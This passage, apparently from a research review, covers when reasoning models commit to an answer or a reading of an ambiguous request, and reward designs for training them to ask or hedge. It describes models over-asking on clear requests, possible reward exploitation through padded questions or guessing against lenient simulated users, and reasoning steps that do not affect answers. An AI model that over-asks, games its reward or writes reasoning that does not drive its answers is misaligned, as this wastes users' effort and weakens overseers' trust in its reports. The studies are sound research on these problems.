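The measure has a serious weakness for this purpose because it tracks the probability of the correct answer, not of the answer the model eventually gives. A model that settles early on a wrong answer therefore looks uncommitted. The main text's definition of a confabulated step only requires this probability to be steady, so it could also include steps where the probability stays low after the correct answer has appeared in the written reasoning. The agreement rate ranged from 4.4% to 91.6% across tasks and models.

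The experiments that changed the traces are more convincing. Cutting a trace off at a confabulated step gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. That could be because confabulated steps tend to come later, which leaves the model with more of its reasoning. But when Li and colleagues replaced the text of confabulated steps, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring steps lowered it more. At least some of the text after the answer has formed seems to make no difference to the result.

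### Failures that lock in early

If a model commits early to a wrong answer, the start of its reasoning might be enough to predict the failure. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) distinguish these committed failures from persistent uncertainty, where the model remains unsure to the end. They measured how uncertain a model was about each token, for instance by how evenly it spread its probability over the possible next tokens. They then trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from either the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of the reasoning or the whole trace.

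Failures were classed as committed when the opening part of a reasoning trace predicted them better than the whole trace did. This held for 14 of 23 combinations of model and test set, and the other nine showed persistent uncertainty. For example, Gemma 4 31B showed committed failure on a set of programming problems, while Llama 3.1 8B showed persistent uncertainty on competition mathematics.

The evidence for two separate kinds of failure is weak. In most of the 14 committed cases, the advantage of the opening stretch was within the margin of error, and pooled across them it was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Thoria and colleagues point out that the advantage was positive in all 14, but those cases were put in the group because it was positive. Picking the best of several lengths also favours the opening.

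The "commitment point" is how much of a trace's opening best predicts failure, which may not be where the model's preference stopped changing. The labels describe a model's failures across a whole test set, so they don't show when the model settled on a reading in any single trace.

Thoria and colleagues warn that a model that commits to a wrong path may repeat its mistake in every sample, making agreement between samples falsely reassuring. The same could happen when a model commits to one reading of an instruction. If all 50 samples delete by date, their agreement is no evidence that the employee meant the date. Samples can also commit early without agreeing. In the earlier example, where 35 samples delete by date and 15 by version, every sample might settle on its reading in its first sentence.

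### Why the estimates differ

Other studies also differ on when the answer becomes fixed. In *Concise-9B* (2026), half of the traces had reached their final answer within the first 36% of the reasoning. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined only image questions that the model got wrong. In those cases, the wrong option typically took the lead after the first quarter of the reasoning and kept it. By contrast, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that when models without a thinking mode gave a wrong answer, the step that mattered most was often the one that stated that answer, which suggests that they came up with it at the end.

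Much of this depends on the task. In Datta and colleagues' tests, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that never changed ranged from 19% to 98% across tasks. The right tool is often clear from the request, while the answer to a mathematics problem has to be calculated. Trace length matters too. In the maze, the median commitment came 32% of the way through the shortest quarter of traces and 60% of the way through the longest quarter, so a study of easy problems will tend to find earlier commitment.

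The measures also differ in ways that affect when commitment appears to happen. *Concise-9B* checked the answer only every 2,048 tokens and calls this conservative, because an answer can settle up to one interval before the check that first shows it. But checks this infrequent can also miss an answer that changed and changed back, which would make commitment look too early. Zhang and colleagues require a margin, so their measure places commitment later than the one Okcu and colleagues use, which has no margin.

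A more serious problem is that forcing a model to answer before it finishes reasoning may make it choose an answer it had not yet settled on. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, stopped the same traces at the same points and asked for the answer in two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. If the model had already settled on an answer, the wording should have made little difference.

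Repeating an answer isn't reliable evidence that a model has committed to it, either. On one mathematics problem, a model answered 37 at ten checks in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues followed 1,500 traces of a small DeepSeek model. In 736 of them, the model gave the same answer at several successive checks but later abandoned it, and 84% of those 736 ended with the right answer. Stopping the model early would have left many of these traces with a wrong answer.

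The first answer a model writes may be only a placeholder. This weakens claims that the model "had decided" from the first sentence, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a placeholder can match the final answer by luck. It doesn't undermine findings about the last change of answer, since dropping a placeholder counts as a change.

### From answers to readings

All of these studies measure when a model commits to an answer on tasks with one clear reading, such as "Is the total even?" When a request is ambiguous, a model can settle on a reading and an answer at different times. It might adopt the date reading in its first sentence but keep changing the list of files as it reconsiders the cutoff. Or it might settle on the files early because both readings select the same ones, and never choose a reading.

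*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring when a model settles on a reading. People who hear "Some boys play" usually infer that not all of them do, although the sentence is literally true even if they all play. The researchers asked models whether the speaker believes that not all boys play, with "yes" corresponding to the everyday reading and "no" to the literal one. They varied how long each model could think, and also cut off its reasoning at successive points to see which reading it would choose.

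Qwen3-8B's reading of "some" depended on how long the model thought. Compared with no thinking, the everyday reading was 37 points more common when the model thought for 128 tokens and 5 points more common at 512 tokens, but 22 points less common at 1,024 tokens and 28 points less common with no limit. In the cut-off traces, too, the everyday reading was ahead early on and the literal one was ahead at the end. With thinking, 30 of 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally, but two versions of DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally.

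Reconsidering its first reading often made the model less accurate, so models don't always go wrong by settling too soon. They can also commit late to a reading that fewer people would have meant. When Kou and colleagues took the answer from the first 128 tokens of reasoning, two 8B models became more accurate at judging whether a sentence with a word like "some" was an adequate description, and they did no worse on literal questions.

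The experiment still differs from an assistant's ordinary work because the question told the model to think about what the speaker meant. An assistant carrying out a request may reason without ever considering what the user meant.

Even when a model's reasoning trace mentions an ambiguity, its response may not. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave data-science agents tasks with an essential choice left open, such as which column of a table to predict. Some models often noted in their reasoning or code that nobody had specified the column. Yet at most 4% of any model's final answers presented the choice as an assumption the user could change. Searching a trace for the word "ambiguous" therefore reveals little about when, or whether, the model settled on one reading.

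### Timing the choice of a reading

Zhang and colleagues' log-odds could be adapted to readings by scoring one continuation for each reading instead of one for each answer. Let $x_k$ be the employee's request together with the first $k$ sentences of the assistant's reasoning. After each sentence, a researcher could compare two ways of going on, such as "So 'old' means from before last year" and "So 'old' means replaced by a newer version":

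$$D_k = S(\text{date} \mid x_k) - S(\text{version} \mid x_k).$$

A positive value means the assistant prefers the date reading, and a negative value means it prefers the version reading. The files it finally deletes show which reading it acted on. Commitment occurs at the first sentence after which that reading is ahead by at least 2 and never falls behind again. The values below are invented to show three possible traces, each starting from a 70% preference for the date reading.

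| Sentences written | Early commitment | Late commitment | No commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | −2.7 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 5.0 | −4.2 | 0.1 |

In the early trace, the first sentence might be "The user wants everything from before last year gone", and nothing afterwards changes that reading. In the late trace, the date reading passes the margin after two sentences. The assistant then opens the file that explains how the team marks its old reports, and it commits to the version reading after the fifth sentence. A researcher who stopped measuring after the second sentence would have wrongly recorded a commitment to the date reading.

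In the last trace, neither reading becomes clearly more likely than the other. An assistant in that position could reasonably ask which one the user meant. If it deletes by date without comment, the random sampling of a word in the final command may have determined the choice.

A longer or odder sentence has a lower probability whatever the model prefers, so the researcher should use several wordings of each test sentence and check the scores on requests that have only one reading. The test sentences also bring up the meaning of "old", which the assistant might not have considered. To avoid this, the researcher could instead compare the probabilities of commands that delete two files, each covered by a different reading, such as the unrevised report from 2019 and last Tuesday's draft. This would show which reading the model favors without mentioning either.

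Resampling regenerates the rest of a reasoning trace many times from chosen points to see where the continuations lead, without forcing the model to say anything. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses this method because, it argues, one trace is an inadequate basis for interpreting a model's reasoning. Its experiments test questions such as whether sentences about self-preservation affect a model's decisions. They do not cover competing readings of a request, but the method would apply to them too.

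A researcher could let the assistant continue 50 times from the point each row of the table describes, working in a copy of the folder, and count how often it deletes by date. If the true rate were 70%, the measured rate would typically be within about 6 or 7 points of it. This takes far more computing than scoring two commands, but it catches later switches between readings that a forced answer would miss. For example, the score of 2.6 after the first sentence of the early trace corresponds to a 93% preference for the date reading. If only 60% of the continuations from there delete by date, the assistant hasn't committed to that reading, despite the high score.

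The same method can test whether a particular sentence fixed the reading. The researcher would remove "The user wants everything from before last year gone" and let the assistant continue from there. *Thought Branches* notes that a model may write the same thing again later, so it counts how many times the researcher must remove a sentence's content before it stops reappearing. If the assistant keeps returning to the date reading, the preference was probably there before the sentence. If it chooses the version reading half the time, writing that sentence fixed the reading.

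## Training models to ask or to hedge

The simplest way to stop an assistant from silently choosing the date reading is to tell it to ask when a request is unclear. When Dutta and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 this instruction, it made far fewer wrong assumptions but kept asking after the user had already explained. Training might do better because it can reward a model for asking questions that resolve the ambiguity and for answering clear requests without asking.

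### Why prompting falls short

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tried several prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, before training it. Their main test set, PACIFIC, contains questions about companies' financial tables. Its annotators marked about 16% of the questions as ambiguous, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", asked about a table that covers 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o played the user and had access to the intended year.

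When prompted to answer directly, the model scored 0.312 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. When prompted to always ask a clarifying question first, it scored 0.177. When allowed to choose, it scored 0.481, but it asked for clarification on about 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

The wording of the questions was also a problem. In the carryforward example, a prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated that the question was about the carryforward, and the model gave a wrong total. A trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

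More elaborate instructions can make even a stronger model's responses worse. *It Depends* tested GPT-4o on questions like "Why can it fly?", asked after a conversation had mentioned a helicopter, an owl and a drum. One prompt told the model to apply common sense first and to ask only if doubt remained. The share of acceptable responses fell from 81% to 44%, because about half the time the model explained either the helicopter or the owl and ignored the other.

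### Measuring whether a reply helped

Li and colleagues' training method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each query several times and can ask up to three questions per attempt before it answers. A program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score has three parts, the first of which is the F1 of the final answer.

The second part measures how much the user's reply helped. Li and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Let $x$ be the query and conversation so far, $a$ the model's question, $u$ the user's reply and $y^*$ the correct answer. The information gain is

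$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{frozen}}(y^* \mid x, a, u) - \log P_{\text{frozen}}(y^* \mid x, a).$$

If the reply makes the correct answer three times as probable, the gain is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A vague question usually gets a reply that adds nothing new, so its gain is close to zero. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3.

The third part is a bonus that depends on whether annotators marked the query as ambiguous. On an ambiguous query, the model gets +0.3 if it asks and −0.3 if it doesn't. On a clear query, it gets −0.3 if it asks and nothing if it doesn't.

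The invented numbers below show five attempts at the carryforward question. Without a reply, the frozen copy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30.

| Attempt | Probability after the reply | Credit for the question | F1 | Bonus | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, answers correctly | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1 | +0.3 | 1.3 |
| Asks for more context, answers wrongly | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
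| Guesses 2019, correctly | – | – | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Guesses 2018, wrongly | – | – | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Adds the two years together | – | – | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Training compares each attempt with the others. Let $R_i$ be the final score of attempt $i$ and $r_{i,t}$ the credit for the question it asks at position $t$. The weight on that question is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{sd}(R)} + \frac{r_{i,t} - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}.$$

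The rest of the attempt gets only the first term. The final scores have a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.61, so the first term is 1.57 for the first attempt and −0.07 for the second. The second term is +1 for "Which year?" and −1 for the request for context, which brings the totals to 2.57 and −1.07. Training therefore favours the precise question over the vague one, even though both earned the bonus.

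If only one of the five attempts asks a question, its credit equals the mean, so the second term is zero. The information gain therefore has little effect on a model that rarely asks, so the bonus has to get it asking first.

### What each part of the reward changed

Li and colleagues first trained the model to imitate about 1,300 example conversations that contained clarifying questions. It still never asked one in the test. They then applied reinforcement learning with different parts of the reward:

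| Training | F1 | F1 when the model asked | Asked, on ambiguous | Asked, on clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Final answer and information gain | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three parts | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus accounted for most of the change in how often the model asked, and adding the information gain improved the answers that followed its questions. Freezing the copy also seems to matter, because when the model in training scored its own questions, F1 fell to 0.607 and the model asked questions for only 23% of the ambiguous queries. Li and colleagues think this happened because a question's score then shifts as the model changes.

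Each row comes from a single training run, and another test suggests that luck may account for some of the differences. F1 was 0.736 with no bonus, 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.795 with 0.3 and 0.703 with 0.5. There is no obvious reason why a small bonus should be worse than none, or why changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 should lower F1 more than removing it. The bonus's effect on how often the model asks is too large for luck to explain.

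### Asking too much

The model asks for clarification on 26% of clear queries, which are much more common than ambiguous ones. In 100 PACIFIC questions, about 16 are ambiguous and 84 are clear. At the rates in the last row of the table, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the ambiguous questions and 22 of the clear ones, so about three in five of its requests would be unnecessary.

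The bonus encourages this. Let $a$ be the probability, given what the model can tell from the query, that annotators marked it as ambiguous. The average bonus is $0.3a - 0.3(1-a)$ for asking and $-0.3a$ for answering at once. Asking earns more whenever $a$ is above one third, whatever the size of the bonus. If the model also got +0.3 for answering a clear query directly, the threshold would be one half. Li and colleagues deliberately left that reward out, which made the model favor asking.

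This reward doesn't always lead to over-asking, though. Gemma-2-9B, another small model trained with the same recipe, asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of the clear ones. By the same calculation, about one interruption in six would be unnecessary.

How often a model asks for clarification also depends on the kind of question. CIGAsk asked only 9.4% of the time on NQ Open, a set of search-engine questions it had not trained on. That was probably too little, although Li and colleagues present it as restraint. AmbigQA draws on the same source of questions, and its annotators found more than half of them ambiguous.

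### Three other things to reward

Other researchers have rewarded different qualities in a question. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to book restaurants, hotels and trains. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to question people who report software bugs and to pass their replies to a separate coding agent. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to find out what picture a person wants.

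| Task | What the reward measures | What the trainer needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions (CIGAsk) | Correct answers, helpful replies, asking only when the query is ambiguous | Correct answers and ambiguity labels | F1 rose from 0.581 to 0.795 |
| Bookings | The format of the response and a judge's rating of the question | A judge model | Completed tasks rose from 25.6% to 46.2% |
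| Software bugs | Whether questions are new, specific, answerable and about useful information | A complete version of each report | The agent fixed 22.4% of bugs without questions and 36.8% with them |
| Pictures | The share of hidden details in the final description | A complete description | Recovered details rose from 27.7% to 78.2% |

The booking recipe needs the least information. Claude Sonnet 4 rates each clarifying question for qualities such as relevance and specificity, and the model being trained gets no reward for completing the booking. But it earns the full format score only if it asks a question, and nothing penalises an unnecessary one. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit the reward with long or repetitive questions. That didn't happen in their test, where conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

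The judge's ratings may have added little beyond showing the model what happens when it doesn't ask. Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of conversations with the same goal, one in which the assistant asked and succeeded and one in which it didn't ask and failed. That version completed 45.7% of tasks, well within the margin of error of the 46.2% completed with the ratings.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues first studied which missing information does the most harm. When they removed details from bug reports, the coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages seemed to matter most, although the margins of error overlapped. They then trained the model on 3,000 examples of good questions, followed by reinforcement learning on 1,000 reports, with the reward

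$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{specific}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}}\right).$$

The order of the checks matters because a set with too many answerable but useless questions gets zero at the first check and skips the rest. An example of such a question is "What exit code does the build return?" when the report already states that the build fails with exit code 1.

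The examples alone raised the success rate from 22.4% to 24.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 36.8%. With GPT-5's questions the rate was 35.6%, a difference of three bugs across 250 reports. The trained model's main advantage is that it asked fewer questions, 3.0 per report compared with GPT-5's 5.1. For both models, the complete report contained the answer to only about 37% of the questions. Every report in the test lacked something, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would ask unnecessary questions about a complete one.

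### Hidden details and real people

Pranav and colleagues started from long descriptions of photographs. They split each into separate details, hid between one and fifteen of them, and turned the rest into a short request. The assistant asked a simulated user one question per hidden detail and then wrote a full description $y$. If $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 when the description contains hidden detail $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward for $k$ hidden details is

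$$u(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \chi_i(y).$$

When the assistant couldn't ask questions, it recovered 14.8% of the details before training and 13.6% after. Training therefore hadn't made it better at guessing, and the jump to 78.2% came from its questions.

The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people. Each person looked at a photograph and tried to get an image generator to reproduce it, answering the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, the final images were closer to the photographs, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, and rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. This is the best evidence from the four recipes that training against a simulated user can help real users.

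People had to read and write more, though. The average conversation grew from 195 words to 267 because the trained assistant asked longer questions. The reward limited the number of questions but ignored their length, so the assistant lost no reward by putting more into each one.

The assistant also hadn't learned when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask simulated users, it asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This isn't surprising, since it didn't choose the number of questions during training.

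### Labels and correct answers

Most of these rewards rely on information that a developer won't have for ordinary requests. To use CIGAsk for "Delete the old reports", somebody would need a folder, a list of the files the employee wanted deleted, and a label marking the request as ambiguous. The label can't come from the words alone, because in some folders both readings cover the same files.

If annotators miss a second reading and mark the query as clear, the model loses 0.3 for asking about it, so the mistaken label teaches it not to ask about an ambiguous query. Li and colleagues also point out that the model learns the annotators' idea of what is ambiguous, which may suit some groups of users better than others.

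They suggest replacing the labels with an estimate based on how much the model's sampled responses disagree. Such estimates have been weak so far. Zhang and Choi's methods barely beat chance on some tasks, and the ambiguity directions behind DART may represent uncertainty in general.

Vijayvargiya et al. and Pranav et al. avoid the need for labels by removing information from something complete, so the trainer always knows what is missing. This takes little effort, but it mostly produces underspecified requests rather than ambiguous ones.

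CIGAsk also doesn't account for the harm from a wrong guess, which the rule for when to ask depends on. Its bonus is 0.3 whether the request is for a summary or a permanent deletion, so it doesn't train the model to be more careful about the deletion. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies* comes closer to accounting for harm by building an adjustable penalty into training.

### Preference training and ambiguous references

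A model can also learn to bring up the ambiguity without waiting for a reply. *It Depends* used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input. Let $y^+$ be the better response, $y^-$ the worse one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the original model. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

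The loss falls as the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. The constant $\beta$, 0.1 in this experiment, controls how strongly the loss depends on that change.

The training set for Llama 3.1 8B had 1,388 pairs of responses. The worse response in a pair was typically the model's own unacceptable answer to "Why can it fly?" The better one came from another model and mentioned the helicopter and the owl but not the drum. All ambiguous references in training were about flying, while the test questions were about other properties, such as being sweet or made of wood.

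The share of acceptable responses rose from 13.5% to 96.5% after training. Before training, the model answered outright 92% of the time. Afterwards, it asked a question 60% of the time, hedged 36% of the time, and answered outright 4% of the time. It also stopped favouring certain positions in the list. In English, the original model picked the third item 47% of the time and the second 17%, but the trained model picked all three about equally often.

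The 96.5% is based on a lenient standard, under which any clarifying question is acceptable, even one that doesn't mention the candidates. Under a stricter standard, where the response must name every plausible candidate and nothing else, the rate rose from about 4% to 41%, still a large improvement.

The training also made the model more likely to ask or hedge when a reference was clear. When the conversation had mentioned only a helicopter and a drum, "it" could only mean the helicopter, and the original model nearly always explained why helicopters fly. The trained model asked questions or hedged much more often. The training data probably explains this, since only nine of the 1,388 pairs had a clear reference. *It Depends* recommends adding more such pairs. The scoring does not show this problem, because it counts questions and hedges as acceptable even when the reference is clear.

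The new behavior extended to words with several meanings. When asked in French to define such a word, the model gave more than one meaning or acknowledged the ambiguity 98% of the time, up from 15%. Preference training on one kind of ambiguity can therefore improve or worsen how a model handles another.

### An answer for each reading

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B to list up to five readings of a request, each with its own answer. Their method doesn't need anyone to write out the readings or any clarifying questions, only the valid answers to each request. Let $n$ be the number of valid answers, $k$ the number the model lists, and $m$ the number of valid answers among those it lists. The reward is

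$$R = \begin{cases} m/n & \text{if } n > 1 \text{ (ambiguous)} \\ m/k & \text{if } n = 1 \text{ (clear)}. \end{cases}$$

Adding wrong answers to its list doesn't lower the model's reward when the request is ambiguous, but listing two answers to a clear request halves it.

The approach worked best for database queries like the one about horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget. With prompting alone, the model found every valid answer for 3.8% of ambiguous requests. Reinforcement learning raised this to 74.1%, and training the same model to imitate correct lists raised it to 58.8%. On databases that neither version had trained on, the reinforcement-learning version found every valid answer for 49.1% of the requests and the imitation version for 9.1%, so imitation seems to have taught the model more about particular databases than about ambiguity.

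The results were more mixed for questions about a passage of text, such as "What other state ruled it?" The model found every valid answer to 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, up from 45.5% before training. But on clear questions, only 40.7% of the answers it listed were correct, almost unchanged from 40.6%. The part of the reward meant to discourage extra readings had no visible effect.

The mix of training examples may be one reason a model lists two answers when it is in doubt. If it can't tell whether a question has one valid answer or two, listing both scores higher on average when two is more likely than one. The original data had nearly eight clear questions for every ambiguous one, but Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one. A model in doubt therefore did better by listing more answers.

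They argue that when safety is at stake, giving too many readings is better than silently guessing one. That seems right for a database query, provided the descriptions are accurate. People checked 172 pairs of readings and answers and judged that the reading fitted its answer about 91% of the time. In some of the failures, the query didn't do what its description said. A user who can't read database code would choose by the description and wouldn't notice the mismatch.

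### The cost of reading a list

A hedge saves the user from replying but gives them more to read. Let the model list its answers with the most likely first, let $p_j$ be the probability that the user wants the $j$-th one, and let each take $r$ minutes to read. If the user stops at the right one, the average extra reading time is

$$r\sum_j (j-1)\,p_j.$$

With three readings at 70%, 20% and 10%, this comes to $0.4r$. If each answer takes half a minute to read, the user spends an extra 0.2 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes to deal with a question. If each answer is a report that takes ten minutes to read, the user spends an extra four minutes, so asking is better. The model should therefore hedge on "Who played Annie?" and ask before it writes a market analysis.

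The estimate assumes that users recognise the right answer as soon as they reach it, and it gets worse as the number of readings grows. Saparina and Lapata suggest that a clarifying question may suit requests with more than five readings. Stating an assumption adds only a line to the response.

Saparina and Lapata compared their model, which lists possible readings, with ACT, which asks clarifying questions. Their model's answers were closer to the correct ones, with an average similarity of 83.0%, compared with 75.1% for ACT. This is weak evidence that listing is better than asking, because the two systems started from different base models. The comparison also left out the user's effort.

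### When the request is for an action

Listing a query for each reading works for "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" because running both is harmless, and the user can ignore the table they didn't want. If the request began with "Delete", running both would remove everything that either reading covers. One reading covers every horror film, so a user who meant the budget condition to apply to both genres would also lose every horror film with a different budget.

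Before a deletion, the assistant has to list what each reading would delete and then wait, so hedging delays the work as long as asking a question would.

A model therefore has to learn when to continue after listing the readings and when to stop. It can't learn this from Saparina and Lapata's reward, because the reward checks only whether the queries return the right results, and both queries for "Show" are safe to run.

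## Testing whether a model asks for the right reason

An assistant told to delete old files might ask, "Do you mean reports from before last year, or drafts that have a newer version?" It may ask because it noticed that "old" fits both sets of files, because it asks before every deletion, or because it asks whenever a request is short. All three reasons produce the same question here, so a test needs requests on which they lead to different behaviour.

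A model may use length as a cue for when to ask, because short requests often do need clarifying. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) reports that people using a search engine found clarifying questions less useful as their queries got longer. A model that asked about short requests and answered long ones would do fairly well in ordinary use. It would do even better on datasets that create clear requests by adding detail to ambiguous ones, since this makes the clear requests longer. The same difference in length may explain some of the probes' accuracy on AmbigQA.

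Asking every time can also look like good judgement. In a pilot for *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models built block structures from instructions and could ask questions without losing points. They asked on almost every underspecified trial, so it was impossible to tell whether they asked out of doubt or habit. The main experiment awarded 10 points for a correct structure and deducted 10 for a wrong one and 5 for a question. Asking then had a higher expected score than guessing only when the model's best guess had less than a 75% chance of being right.

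Other researchers count unnecessary questions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, found rates of unnecessary clarification from 2.6% to 17.3% across models. *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods with similar rates of asking could differ substantially in how well they identified when a question was needed. Both measures can detect a model that always asks, but neither can detect one that decides whether to ask based on a request's length if the clear requests are longer than the ambiguous ones.

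### Facts that change the plan

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, worked out whether each missing fact was worth asking about. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows the missing facts but answers only questions about a specific object, so "Any other constraints?" reveals nothing. These requests are underspecified rather than ambiguous, but here too an agent can ask many questions without asking a useful one.

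Let $\theta$ be the problem without a hidden fact $h$, and $\theta_h$ the same problem with it. The loss $\ell(x;\theta)$ is 1 if plan $x$ is unworkable. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of knowing $h$ is

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\}.$$

The value of knowing whether $h$ holds is the most that the safest plan can lose when the agent doesn't know. For example, suppose the best route is 100 km if a road is open and 120 km if it is closed. The shorter route fails if the road is closed, so the safest plan is the longer one. That route is 20% too long if the road is open, so the value of knowing about the road is 0.2. If the same route is best either way, the value is zero.

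The researchers calculated these values with optimisation software and paired many of the useful facts with decoys that have a value of zero. In one task with two vehicles, vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but changes nothing. A fact can even affect the result without affecting the choice. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same.

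Four models attempted every task. The table shows what they had learned before submitting their first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Unworkable first plans | Useful facts learned | Decoys learned | Useful facts, 17 large tasks | Decoys, 17 large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
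| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | – | – |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. But the three models that regularly asked questions found 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the decoys. This small preference for useful facts is uncertain, because each model attempted each task once and the margins of error overlap. On the 17 large tasks the preference disappeared, although GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions there.

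The comparison is a little harsh on the models because the software has the true return time for vehicle 2 and the agent doesn't. A return time of 9:00 instead of 10:40 might have changed the plan, so asking about vehicle 2 could have been sensible. Even an ideal agent would therefore learn some decoys, but it should still learn noticeably more of the useful facts, because the records show which vehicles have little time to spare.

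### Simulated users who help too much

Nineteen people also played the operator, in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. The people often said only that the plan was wrong. A language model with a simple prompt left the fact out of 7% of its replies.

An agent that never asks can exploit such a helpful user by submitting a plan and waiting for the correction. If replies are independent, the chance that the agent still lacks the fact after two rejections is $0.07^2$, or about 0.5%, with the simulated user and $0.43^2$, or about 18%, with people. Training against the simulated user would therefore penalize wrong guesses too lightly and teach the model to guess when it should ask.

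The danger is greatest when a model can try again after a wrong answer. CIGAsk and the picture assistant avoid this flaw because they end each training attempt at the first answer. They depend instead on how fully the simulated user answers questions. In Ask2Decide, the simulated user revealed slightly less than people did, at 1.24 facts per reply compared with 1.36.

The simulated user wasn't easier in every way. First plans were unworkable in 48.5% of its sessions, compared with 32.9% of the sessions with people, though the final plans were about equally good. Tang and colleagues then built another simulated user, which imitated the people's replies and left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and used it for the results in the table. However, the people weren't dispatchers or nurses, and they worked from written notes with software that checked each plan. An expert might explain more.

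A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, who brought the same 165 airline and shopping requests to one customer service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 1% of the time. Simulated users also tended to supply details early, so the agent didn't have to ask for them.

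In a small trial, a more realistic prompt based on these findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people erred in the opposite direction, and the agent did worse with them than with real users.

Simulated users can still be useful for training. Pranav and colleagues used simulated users who varied in patience and were told never to volunteer details, and the improvement carried over to real people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the conclusions hold. For a model trained to ask, the tests with people should include some who reject a wrong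 answer without explaining why.

### Why spotting ambiguity wasn't enough

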